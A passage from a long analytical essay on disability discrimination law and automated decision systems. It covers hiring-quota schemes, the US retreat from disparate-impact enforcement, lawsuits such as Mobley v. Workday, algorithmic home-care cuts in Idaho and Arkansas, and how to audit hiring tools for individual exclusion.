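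Workers who complained that an employer had refused to assess them individually could not sue together, because the court would have had to make those assessments itself. The result is awkward but not absurd, since some of those workers probably could not have done their jobs safely with any accommodation.

Collective claims are easier when one standard applies to one job. The deaf plaintiffs in *Bates* sued as a class over a single hearing standard for drivers of delivery vans. The EEOC can also sue for a group of workers without asking a court to certify a class. Even so, disability may be harder to litigate collectively than other grounds. *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over hiring software, alleges race, age and disability discrimination, but the group claim the court has conditionally certified is based on age, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

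Group fairness metrics have a similar problem. The selection rate for disabled applicants treats them as interchangeable, as a class action does, although they differ in whether they could do the job. Equalized odds is meant to correct for this by comparing only people who would do the job well. But to identify those people, an auditor needs to know how each would perform with reasonable accommodation, which is the same inquiry that led courts to reject the classes in *Hohider* and *Harris*.

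A class judgment, unlike an audit, binds every class member and may award each of them money, so the court has to know who was wronged. An auditor who calculates a selection rate doesn't decide anyone's claim, so a rate far too crude to prove liability can still be a good reason to investigate.

Some questions also have the same answer for everyone. Whether the insurer's game works with a particular screen reader does not depend on which blind applicant is using it, so a court or an auditor could settle that question once. They could leave for individual cases the question of whether an applicant could process claims, since that varies from person to person.

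### A goal for federal contractors

Governments have also set numerical targets for disabled employment. In the United States, Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act was the basis for a 7% goal for federal contractors. The Labor Department started from census data, which put disabled people at 5.7% of the labor force, and added an allowance for those discouraged from looking for work. Every year, larger contractors compared the share of disabled workers in each group of similar jobs with the goal. A contractor that fell short had to look for barriers and try to remove them, though the shortfall itself did not break the law. An insurer with a federal contract and 1,000 claims clerks, 20 of them disabled, would have had to find out why the number was so low even if nobody had complained.

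The department proposed abolishing the goal in July 2025. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that the department received 651 comments and adopted most of its proposal in August 2026. The goal and the self-identification form that supplied the data ended on September 21, 2026. The department was concerned that some contractors treated the goal as a quota, according to the law firm Seyfarth, although the regulation described it only as a benchmark. Contractors must still provide reasonable accommodation and avoid discrimination, but Section 503 no longer requires them to measure whether disabled people are getting jobs.

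### Quotas in Germany, France and Japan

Many other countries have actual quotas, which an employer must either fill or pay for.

| Country | Employers covered | Quota | Payment for each missing worker | Share of jobs disabled people hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20 or more jobs | 5% | €155 to €815 a month, depending on the shortfall | About 4.4% |
| France | 20 or more employees | 6% | 400 to 600 times the hourly minimum wage a year, or 1,500 times after more than three years of inaction | Between 3% and 4% in private companies |
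| Japan | About 38 or more employees | 2.7% since July 2026 | ¥50,000 a month, for employers with more than 100 employees | 2.4% in private companies in 2024 |

The payments vary widely with how many disabled people an employer has hired. A German insurer with 1,000 jobs should give 50 of them to severely disabled people. If it employs 40, it owes €155 a month for each of the 10 unfilled jobs, or €18,600 a year. If it employs none, it owes €815 a month for each of the 50, or €489,000 a year. Japan also pays a bonus to larger employers that exceed the quota, and can publish the names of companies that persistently miss it.

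The evidence suggests that quotas have modest effects. In *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand for Disabled Workers?*, Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013) studied Austria's similar system by comparing firms just large enough to owe the payment with firms just too small. The payment increased the number of disabled workers by about 12%, or only one extra worker for every 25 firms. Mori and Sakamoto (2018) used a similar method on Japanese manufacturers in *Economic Consequences of Employment Quota System for Disabled People*. They found that the payment raised disabled employment, with no clear evidence that it reduced profits. In France, a study by Barnay and colleagues (2019), subtitled "Better Paying than Hiring", found no benefit in private companies from the 1987 law that introduced the 6% quota.

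Quotas also depend on who counts as disabled. Germany counts mainly people with an official certificate of severe disability, so an employer can move closer to the 5% quota by persuading existing staff to apply for one. In 2018, Japanese government ministries turned out to have counted thousands of employees who did not meet the official definition.

More fundamentally, a quota counts jobs held, so it can't show whether a particular rejection was justified. Suppose the German insurer employs 55 severely disabled people, most of whom became disabled after being hired. It has filled its quota and owes nothing, but its game still rejects every blind applicant. A small engineering firm might miss the quota even though it assessed every disabled applicant fairly and gave them every accommodation they needed.

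EU countries that have disability quotas must also require employers to accommodate individuals. Italy had quotas and subsidies for employing disabled people, but did not require all employers to make reasonable accommodation. In *Commission v Italy* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that Italy's measures were not enough, because the duty must cover all employers and all disabled people. In Britain, a 1944 law set a 3% quota that governments seldom enforced. Parliament replaced it with a duty to accommodate individuals in the Disability Discrimination Act 1995.

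### What only group figures can show

The best argument for keeping group statistics is that some discrimination is invisible in any single case. The blind applicant knows why she failed, because the game did not work with her screen reader. But suppose a different game is merely harder for blind people and halves their chance of passing, from 20% to 10%. Of 40 blind applicants, about 36 fail. A fair game would have failed about 32 of them anyway, so the barrier cost about four people their chance. For any one of the 36, the probability that it made the difference is

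4 / 36 = 11%

A civil court normally requires a claimant to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Any of the 36 who could not explain how the game had hampered her might lose on that point, even though the game had clearly disadvantaged the group. The ADA's language on tests that tend to screen out a class fits this case well, and the effect is likely to show only in group figures. The insurer would need about 107 blind applicants to detect the difference reliably, so the figures would probably have to come from a vendor that serves many employers.

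Most rejected applicants also have much less information than the blind applicant. Someone whom a chatbot rejects because of an employment gap gets the same brief email as everyone else and has no reason to connect the rejection with a past illness. Such people seldom complain, and few complaints lead to a lawsuit by the EEOC. The agency receives more than 88,000 complaints a year (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). According to the law firm Littler (2026), it filed about 97 lawsuits over substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, or roughly one for every 900 complaints. The agency resolves many complaints without suing, and private lawyers also bring cases, but because the agency can sue so rarely, it needs some way to find the employers whose practices affect the most people.

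The EEOC has used employers' annual workforce reports to look for race and sex discrimination. Those reports do not cover disability, so the agency has had to rely more on complaints to find employers that discriminate against disabled people.

Recurring barriers are a more practical reason to count. In *Payan*, each blind student could have asked for accessible materials in each course, every term. A college that counted those requests would notice that most of them concerned the same few products, and could replace the products or make the publishers fix them. Counts of accommodation requests are a group statistic that an employer can collect without asking anyone about a diagnosis. They are incomplete, but unlike a selection rate, they can show what is going wrong.

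A single comparison between disabled and non-disabled applicants can still mislead, because the two groups can have equal results even when a tool excludes every blind person. Group figures are most useful when they cover people who face the same barrier and are treated as a reason to investigate further.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has been moving away from group statistics for race and sex as well. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). That September, news outlets reported that the EEOC would stop investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact. The office of Rep. Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees employment law, condemned the change.

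The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made the legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued on June 9, 2026, in response to a request from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The office reasoned that nearly every hiring practice affects some racial group more than another. In its view, if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, the employer's safest course is to adjust decisions until the results are equal, which means making decisions because of race. Its main example was New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

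The office did not declare Title VII's disparate impact provision void. It read the provision as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, and set three limits on it:

- A practice is justified if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are presumptively job-related.
- The worker must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
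- The worker must also prove that an alternative with less impact would serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account.

The insurer's first program had an impact ratio of 0.67 for group B. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the insurer would normally produce a validation study in response. The office counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one common type of study. Under the opinion, the insurer would only have to show that the program was a reasonable way to choose clerks. The rejected applicants would have to find a better program and prove that it worked as well and cost no more.

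The office has a point that an employer looking only at the ratio may well be tempted to adjust the numbers instead of improving the test. The office's reading of the business-necessity defense is harder to reconcile with the statute. In 1989 the Supreme Court gave workers the final burden of proving that a practice was unjustified, and in 1991 Congress moved that burden to employers. Presuming that ordinary tests are job-related shifts much of it back to workers.

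Courts do not have to follow the opinion, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reported that former agency leaders called it a risk to employers. An employer that stopped checking its tests because of the opinion could still be sued over them.

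The EEOC has moved to rescind the Uniform Guidelines through two separate actions, as the National Law Review explained in July. One rule would withdraw the agency's interpretation, including the four-fifths rule and the validation standards. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. The agency sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but by early December it had apparently missed its November target for a final rule. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, announced that it has removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations.

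In July 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce reports that larger employers have filed since 1966. The reports give the number of workers of each sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The majority considered the data unnecessary for enforcement and too expensive to collect. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, replied that employers and investigators need such data for disparate impact analyses and validation studies, according to a legal update from Seyfarth.

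A low impact ratio for race or sex now carries much less risk of federal enforcement, but it can still lead to a private or state case, so employers have reason to keep calculating it. The National Law Review advises them to do so through lawyers to keep the results confidential. Employers may keep auditing their hiring programs about as often as before, but outsiders may see fewer of the results.

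### Why the ADA stands on a different footing

Congress put the screen-out test in the ADA itself, so an agency cannot withdraw it. The constitutional argument is also much weaker for disability. Courts apply their strictest review to laws that classify people by race, but the Supreme Court declined to treat intellectual disability similarly in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). The Office of Legal Counsel used similar reasoning to set age discrimination aside, saying that age is not a "suspect class" and does not raise the same problems, but it did not discuss the ADA.

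The ADA also does not expose employers to the kind of lawsuit New Haven faced. White firefighters could sue the city for discarding its exam because Title VII protects every race. Since 2008, the ADA has expressly barred claims that an employer discriminated against someone for not having a disability. If the insurer withdraws its game because blind applicants cannot play it, sighted applicants who did well have no ADA claim.

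The opinion could still affect disability cases indirectly. Title VII and the ADA both require a test to be job-related and "consistent with business necessity", so an employer might argue that if necessity means "helpful" in Title VII, it means the same in the ADA. The best reply is that the office adopted its reading to avoid a constitutional problem that disability law does not raise. The ADA also requires the employer to show that reasonable accommodation would not be enough, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that the rejected person must find the alternative.

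How a complaint is labeled may matter more in practice. Lawyers often describe screen-out claims as a form of disparate impact, and news outlets reported in September 2025 that the EEOC would stop investigating complaints based only on that theory. A disabled applicant who presents her complaint as a statistical disparity might therefore get no help from the agency, and would probably do better to describe how the test disadvantaged her and what accommodation she needed.

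Claims about public services are more vulnerable to changes in the law. The screen-out rule for state and local government is in a Justice Department regulation, and the disparate impact doctrine under Section 504 rests largely on an assumption the Supreme Court made in *Choate*. In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programs. It could try to do the same to its disability regulations. If it succeeded, a blind person turned away by a benefits program would have to rely more on the statute's general wording.

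## Challenges to automated decisions in courts and agencies

Courts have rarely had to apply disability law to a hiring algorithm. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), experts have suggested that this is because many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI and because suing over new technology is complicated. *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in February 2023, has gone furthest. It has produced several rulings on what an applicant must allege, but none on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

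### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruiting software to more than 11,500 organizations. Someone who clicks on a job advertisement may arrive at a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and upload a résumé. The software may then compare the résumé with the job, depending on which features the employer has switched on.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One job allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

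Mobley's disability claim was mainly about the Workday-branded assessment or personality test that many of the jobs required. He alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests, and that the software used the results to recommend whom to reject. The EEOC described the same kind of screen-out in its example of a personality test that asks about optimism.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Mobley had not shown how the law applied to a software vendor or identified a specific practice that caused a disparity. He then filed a more detailed version.

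In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate impact claims over race, age and disability proceed. The ADA defines "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to its software, such as rejecting applicants. She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way". She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it finds workers for employers.

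Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know this. The employers do not intend to discriminate, so if the vendor is not liable either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

The gap is smaller for disability, since an employer can violate the ADA's screen-out rule without knowing that anyone was disabled. The ruling still matters in practice because without it, Mobley might have had to sue a hundred employers separately before finding out which of them had used the software to screen him.

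At that stage the judge had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true and ask only whether they were plausible. She relied on the number of rejections, their timing, and his allegation that Workday trained its software on biased data. The number is weaker evidence than it looks. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications, or 7.6%. If each of 100 applications had an independent 7.6% chance of success, the chance that all of them would fail is

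0.924^100 ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,700

Someone applying for competitive jobs, with a 2% chance of success each time, has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of being rejected 100 times in a row. The rejections Mobley received in the middle of the night are better evidence than the number of rejections that software made the decision. Neither the number nor the timing shows whether the software reacted to his race, age or depression, or to something else.

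### From missing facts to alleged proxies

The disability claim became harder to make when other plaintiffs joined. On March 6, 2026, Lin dismissed the ADA claim of one of them, Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities (HR Dive, 2026). In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing explained that the complaint described tests that could reveal anxiety or depression, but not how any tool could detect cancer or asthma. She doubted that screening software could do so yet, but expected the argument to succeed in future cases with different facts.

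Lin allowed Hughes to file a new complaint. The plaintiffs did so three weeks later, alleging that the software relied on proxies "commonly correlated" with conditions such as cancer and asthma: interruptions in employment, medical leave, and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

On June 22, 2026, Lin let the claim proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe a narrower decision than the ruling on proxies presented in news reports. Workday had argued that Hughes was introducing a theory the court had not authorized. Lin replied that she had given Hughes permission to add these allegations. She did not find that Workday's software penalizes employment gaps, and Hughes had not yet had to prove that it does.

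Workday denies all the claims. It told Reuters, in a statement carried by Claims Journal, that its software assesses applicants only on their qualifications, not on protected traits such as disability. The company also said it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. It had earlier told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify protected traits.

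Even if this is true, it may not answer Hughes. Work history is an ordinary job qualification, and it includes gaps. A program that rewards recent, continuous experience could lower the score of someone who spent ten months in cancer treatment, even if it had no information about the cancer. Workday's tests could rule this out only if the company knew which applicants had been ill or had examined how its software treats gaps. Evidence that the software ignores gaps would be a stronger answer.

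Hughes would also have to show that particular employers used the relevant feature, and then prove the usual elements of a screen-out claim.

### Why the age claim moved faster

The age claim involved the same software and the same lack of information, but it has become a group case. Four other people over 40 joined Mobley, alleging that employers had rejected nearly all of their hundreds of applications without an interview. On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that each person must choose to join. More than 15,000 people have joined.

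The standard for this step is low. Mobley met it by alleging a unified policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday called the ruling procedural and said it relied on "allegations, not evidence", KEYT reported.

The age discrimination statute allows this kind of collective action, while people suing under the ADA must meet the stricter requirements for a class action. Age claims also avoid some of the individual questions that have defeated disability classes, because everyone in the collective is over 40 and no one has to show what they could have done with a reasonable accommodation.

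Workday also tried to end the age claim by arguing that the statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, but Lin rejected that argument in March 2026. In July she refused to let the company appeal the ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

The next decision will cover disability as well. On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments:

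- Workday is a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to consider job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
- Two different companies built the three features that the plaintiffs challenge, and each customer chooses whether to use them and how to configure them.
- There is no evidence that the software scored or screened most of the 15,000 people in the age collective.
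- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data that Workday had to hand over do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument has some merit. If applicants did equally badly at employers that had the features turned off, the features may not have caused the rejections. But most applications fail everywhere, so a list of rejections could look the same at both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection somewhat more likely. A useful comparison would need the rate at which similar applicants succeed at each kind of employer.

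The features could also be a problem for the disability class. Two measure how well an application matches a job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Mobley's disability claim in 2024 was based on a personality test, but none of these features, as described, is one. Hughes's theory about employment gaps seems to fit the features better. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

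### The ACLU's complaints

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has challenged other hiring products before government agencies. On October 6, 2026, it asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells Emotify, a test that is supposed to measure emotional intelligence. Candidates match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions.

The ACLU (2026) alleges that Emotify "closely mirrors" diagnostic tests for autism and related conditions. It therefore concludes that the test may screen out qualified autistic people and is probably a medical examination or a disability-related inquiry, which both the ADA and California law forbid before a conditional job offer.

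The second conclusion would be easier to establish. An autistic applicant would have to prove screen-out by showing that the test lowered their result and kept them from getting a job, whereas the questions and what the answers reveal may be enough to prove that a test is a medical examination. For that claim, it would not matter how Criteria calculates the score, or even whether autistic people fail.

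*Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005) is a helpful precedent. A chain of stores required employees seeking promotion to take a psychological questionnaire that doctors also use to help diagnose mental illness. The company said it used the questionnaire only to measure personality traits, but a federal appeals court held that it was a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness. Emotify is a harder case, since the ACLU alleges only that it resembles a clinical test. An employer could reply that recognizing emotions is a skill some jobs require, and that measuring a skill is not a diagnosis. That reply would be more convincing if the job were crisis counselor rather than claims clerk.

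California may also be a favorable state for bringing a complaint against a vendor. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under California's employment discrimination law. Lin relied on that decision when she let the California claims against Workday proceed.

The ACLU's complaint against Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which sells a video interview platform, concerns one person's experience. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) gives the account of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. She had worked for Intuit every season since 2019, with good feedback and a bonus each year. In 2024 her supervisor encouraged her to apply for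 a seasonal manager job.

The application required D.K. to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform, which allegedly used speech recognition to transcribe her answers. Such software tends to make more errors with deaf speakers. She says she asked for an accommodation and did not get one. Intuit rejected her, and she received feedback to give "concise and direct answers" and "practice active listening".

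The complaint also alleges that Intuit knew about the problem. D.K. had received low scores on measures that depended on speech recognition, although customers who spoke to her by phone had praised her. Intuit allegedly responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat.

Both companies denied the allegations. HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment in the interview, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. If HireVue is right, much of the argument about biased scoring fails. The accommodation claim could survive, because an employer must make reasonable adjustments to an interview whether a person or a program evaluates it. That claim would depend more on what D.K. asked for and how Intuit responded than on the software's error rate.

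D.K. has unusually good evidence for someone challenging a hiring tool. She knew which product the employer used, had requested an adjustment, had years of performance reviews, and received written feedback that she could connect with her disability. Her complaint went to the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division, but the allegations remain unproven.

An earlier complaint used consumer protection law instead. In May 2024 the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission to act against Aon, a consulting firm that also sells hiring tests. According to Legal Dive, the ACLU alleged that Aon falsely calls its tests "bias-free" when they carry a high risk of screening out autistic people and others. Aon replied that it designs its tools to be fair to everyone. Because the complaint challenges Aon's advertising, it does not depend on finding an applicant who can explain why they failed.

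### Formulas that cut home care

Disabled people have had more success challenging the formulas that governments use to allocate care. Courts in Idaho and Arkansas stopped two such formulas without deciding whether they discriminated. The courts relied on the rules for making regulations and on due process, the constitutional duty to treat people fairly before taking away something they are entitled to.

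Idaho's Medicaid program pays for services that help adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and a statistical formula converted the assessment into an annual budget. In 2011 many participants learned that their budgets would fall. When they asked why, the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho sued, and the case came to cover about 4,000 people.

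In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that blocked the cuts while the case continued. The state's notices gave people their new budgets without adequately explaining the reduction, so they could not tell whether they had grounds to appeal. The Supreme Court had held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that people facing the loss of welfare benefits must get notice of the reasons and a chance to contest them.

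The lawsuit also forced the state to disclose how the formula worked. The state had built it from past records, but had discarded about two-thirds of them because of errors and missing information. In 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, held that the formula was so unreliable that it produced arbitrary budgets and violated due process. He required the state to fix it, test it regularly, and make sure participants had suitable help with appeals. In a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to involve participants in developing a new system, but the work took far longer than planned.

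Arkansas had a similar program for people with physical disabilities who needed help at home with tasks such as eating and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

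The lawyers who challenged the system found that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people, and that a vendor had installed a version that left out diabetes. Some answers in the assessments were accurate but absurd. Kevin De Liban, one of the lawyers, has described an amputee who was recorded as having no foot problems because he had no foot.

The state lost because it gave inadequate public notice, not because of these errors. Arkansas law requires agencies to tell the public about a proposed rule and invite comments, but the state's notice had not explained that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm. The court accepted evidence that people had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and missed treatment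 because of the cuts. In 2018 the trial judge permanently barred the state from using the rule unless it followed the proper procedure, and the state later adopted a different system.

Unlike the Idaho ruling, which required a better formula, the Arkansas ruling required a better process, so Arkansas could in principle have published the same formula, considered the comments and adopted it again.

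Group fairness metrics would have been little use in either state, because everybody in both programs was disabled or had a serious need for care, so there was no non-disabled group to compare them with. An auditor who compared people with different conditions might have noticed the error about cerebral palsy. But Dobbs complained that 32 hours were not enough for her, and her complaint would have been just as strong if the formula had cut everyone's hours by the same proportion.

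### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

A rule in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people and some younger disabled people, addresses this complaint more directly. It applies to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. Since January 2024, a plan deciding whether care is medically necessary has had to consider the particular patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. If the plan intends to deny care as unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional must review the decision first.

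The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving the hospital, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone and has to check the patient's actual condition. Suppose software predicts 17 days because that is the median for similar patients. Even if the median is correct, about half of those patients would need to stay longer.

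The agency proposed further rules on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the version it adopted in April 2025. It did not repeal the requirement to consider individual circumstances.

Patients have struggled to enforce that requirement themselves. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the insurer cut off nursing care by relying on a program called nH Predict instead of doctors' judgments. They also allege that patients win about 90% of their appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure does not mean 90% of all denials were wrong. UnitedHealth says the program only guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

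In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the Medicare statute overrides state laws that regulate the same subject. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case may therefore depend more on that promise than on the Medicare rule.

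### Having to explain a hidden tool

Hughes lost her claim in March 2026 because she could not say how Workday's software had disadvantaged her. Workday and the employers had most of the information she needed. A plaintiff normally gets such information through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, but a court can dismiss a claim before then. Hughes got past this problem by alleging a plausible mechanism, and she had the advantage of joining a lawsuit that was already three years old.

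Plaintiffs must allege facts first because defending a lawsuit is expensive, and without some threshold anyone who failed to get a job could demand a vendor's source code. But the threshold is harder to meet when challenging a scoring program than a paper test, because the applicant usually sees only a rejection. Burrows points out that even the employer may be unable to explain why an AI system rejected a qualified person.

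The people in Idaho and Arkansas had two advantages over job applicants. They were already receiving benefits, so they could see what they had lost. And because a government was taking those benefits away, due process required it to give them reasons and a chance to object. Due process does not bind private employers, and an applicant usually has no legal entitlement to a job. Even with due process protection, people in Idaho had to sue to learn how the state had calculated their budgets.

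In another lawsuit, applicants in California allege that Eightfold AI used unverified third-party information to rank candidates by their "likelihood of success" and compiled reports on them without their knowledge or consent, according to HR Dive. Because the alleged wrong is the hidden report, the applicants may not have to show that their scores were discriminatory. If they win, disabled applicants could find it easier to learn what a vendor has recorded about them before they try to prove that it kept them from getting a job.

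## How to audit a decision system for individual exclusion

Employers and vendors can find out how their software disadvantages disabled people much more easily than rejected applicants such as Jill Hughes can, and they can do it before anyone loses a job. An audit for individual exclusion follows the selection process from invitation to rejection. At each stage, the auditor looks for ways a disability could lower a qualified person's result and checks that the person has a practical alternative.

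Suppose the insurer replaces its game with a recorded video interview. Applicants have 90 seconds to answer each of five questions. Software transcribes the answers and scores them for content, speaking pace and eye contact. Everyone who scores at least 0.5 meets a manager. One applicant has dysarthria, a motor speech disorder that makes her speech slow and slurred. She has processed claims for six years, mostly in writing.

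The ADA requires only some of the steps that would protect her. The EEOC recommended others in 2022 guidance on AI that it has since taken down. Two more are suggestions that follow from the ADA's focus on the individual, though neither the statute nor the guidance sets them out.

| Step | Status in US employment law |
|---|---|
| List what the tool measures and which impairments could lower each result | EEOC recommendation |
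| Check that each trait is necessary for the job, even with accommodation | EEOC recommendation; the ADA makes the employer justify the criterion if it screens someone out |
| Test with disabled people and assistive technology | EEOC recommendation |
| Tell applicants beforehand what the tool measures | EEOC recommendation |
| Answer accommodation requests promptly and offer another format or test | ADA requirement, barring undue hardship |
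| Send doubtful cases to a person who can overrule the score | Further suggestion |
| Reassess someone who reports a disability-related problem after a poor result | EEOC recommendation, and often an ADA requirement, because the person is asking for an accommodation |
| Track requests, retests and reversals | Further suggestion, though federal rules already make employers keep accommodation requests for a year |

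### Before anyone takes the test

The auditor starts by listing everything the software measures.

| What the software measures | Impairments that could lower the result | Does a claims clerk need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the answers, from the transcript | Speech impairments, deafness | Yes, but not necessarily in speech |
| Speaking pace | Dysarthria, stuttering | No |
| Eye contact with the camera | Blindness, autism | No |
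| Finishing within 90 seconds | Speech impairments, brain injury | No |

The insurer could remove pace, eye contact and the time limit for everyone, which would also help people who never ask for an accommodation. The last column would differ for another job. If a clerk takes claims by phone, making herself understood may be an essential function, and the auditor would have to ask whether a text channel or a relay service would let her perform it.

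The EEOC advised employers to measure the necessary abilities directly. If a job involves writing reports, software might instead compare an applicant's personality with that of successful report writers. It could then reject someone who writes well but has an unusual personality because of a disability. Asking applicants to write a sample report would avoid this problem. The insurer could similarly ask applicants to process a sample claim.

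Employers that buy a tool need much of this information from the vendor. The EEOC suggested asking whether the vendor made the interface accessible, which alternative formats it offers, and whether any trait the tool measures correlates with particular disabilities. For employers developing their own personality or cognitive tests, the agency suggested involving psychologists throughout development to spot ways the tests might screen out people with autism or mental health conditions.

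A vendor's answers may cover only its own part of the system. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that a résumé parser may be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cutoff. In the insurer's case, one company may supply the speech recognition and another the scoring. The speech recognition vendor may accept a few wrong words, while the scoring vendor assumes that the transcript is correct. The auditor therefore has to test the system as installed at the insurer, and test it again when either vendor changes something.

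From January 1, 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will make this easier by requiring developers to tell employers about a tool's known limitations, the situations in which it should not be used, and any update likely to affect its results. Developers must also say so if they withhold information the employer needs to explain a decision.

Tests with disabled volunteers should cover the whole process. Someone who uses a screen reader should try to open the invitation, find the accommodation link, record an answer and read the rejection notice. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* warns that disabled people may be unable to use a system's interface, read its explanations or check its results, even when developers have carefully reduced bias in the system. In the video interview, a deaf applicant might need captions to check whether the software had transcribed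 an answer correctly.

Volunteers can also help decide what to test. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people with no training in AI to set their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model, in sessions that averaged about 95 minutes. Their criteria covered the model's results and how it reached them, such as which features should count. The study was small and was not about disability, but a volunteer with dysarthria might well propose that speaking pace should not count, a rule that nobody could derive from selection rates.

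### Notice, requests and another format

The applicant with dysarthria needs to know that the software will transcribe her speech and score its pace. A notice that says only "we use AI to evaluate candidates" would not tell her this. The EEOC recommended describing the traits a tool measures, how it measures them, and any disabilities that might lower the result. Applicants should get this information with the invitation, along with a way to request an alternative before the software scores them.

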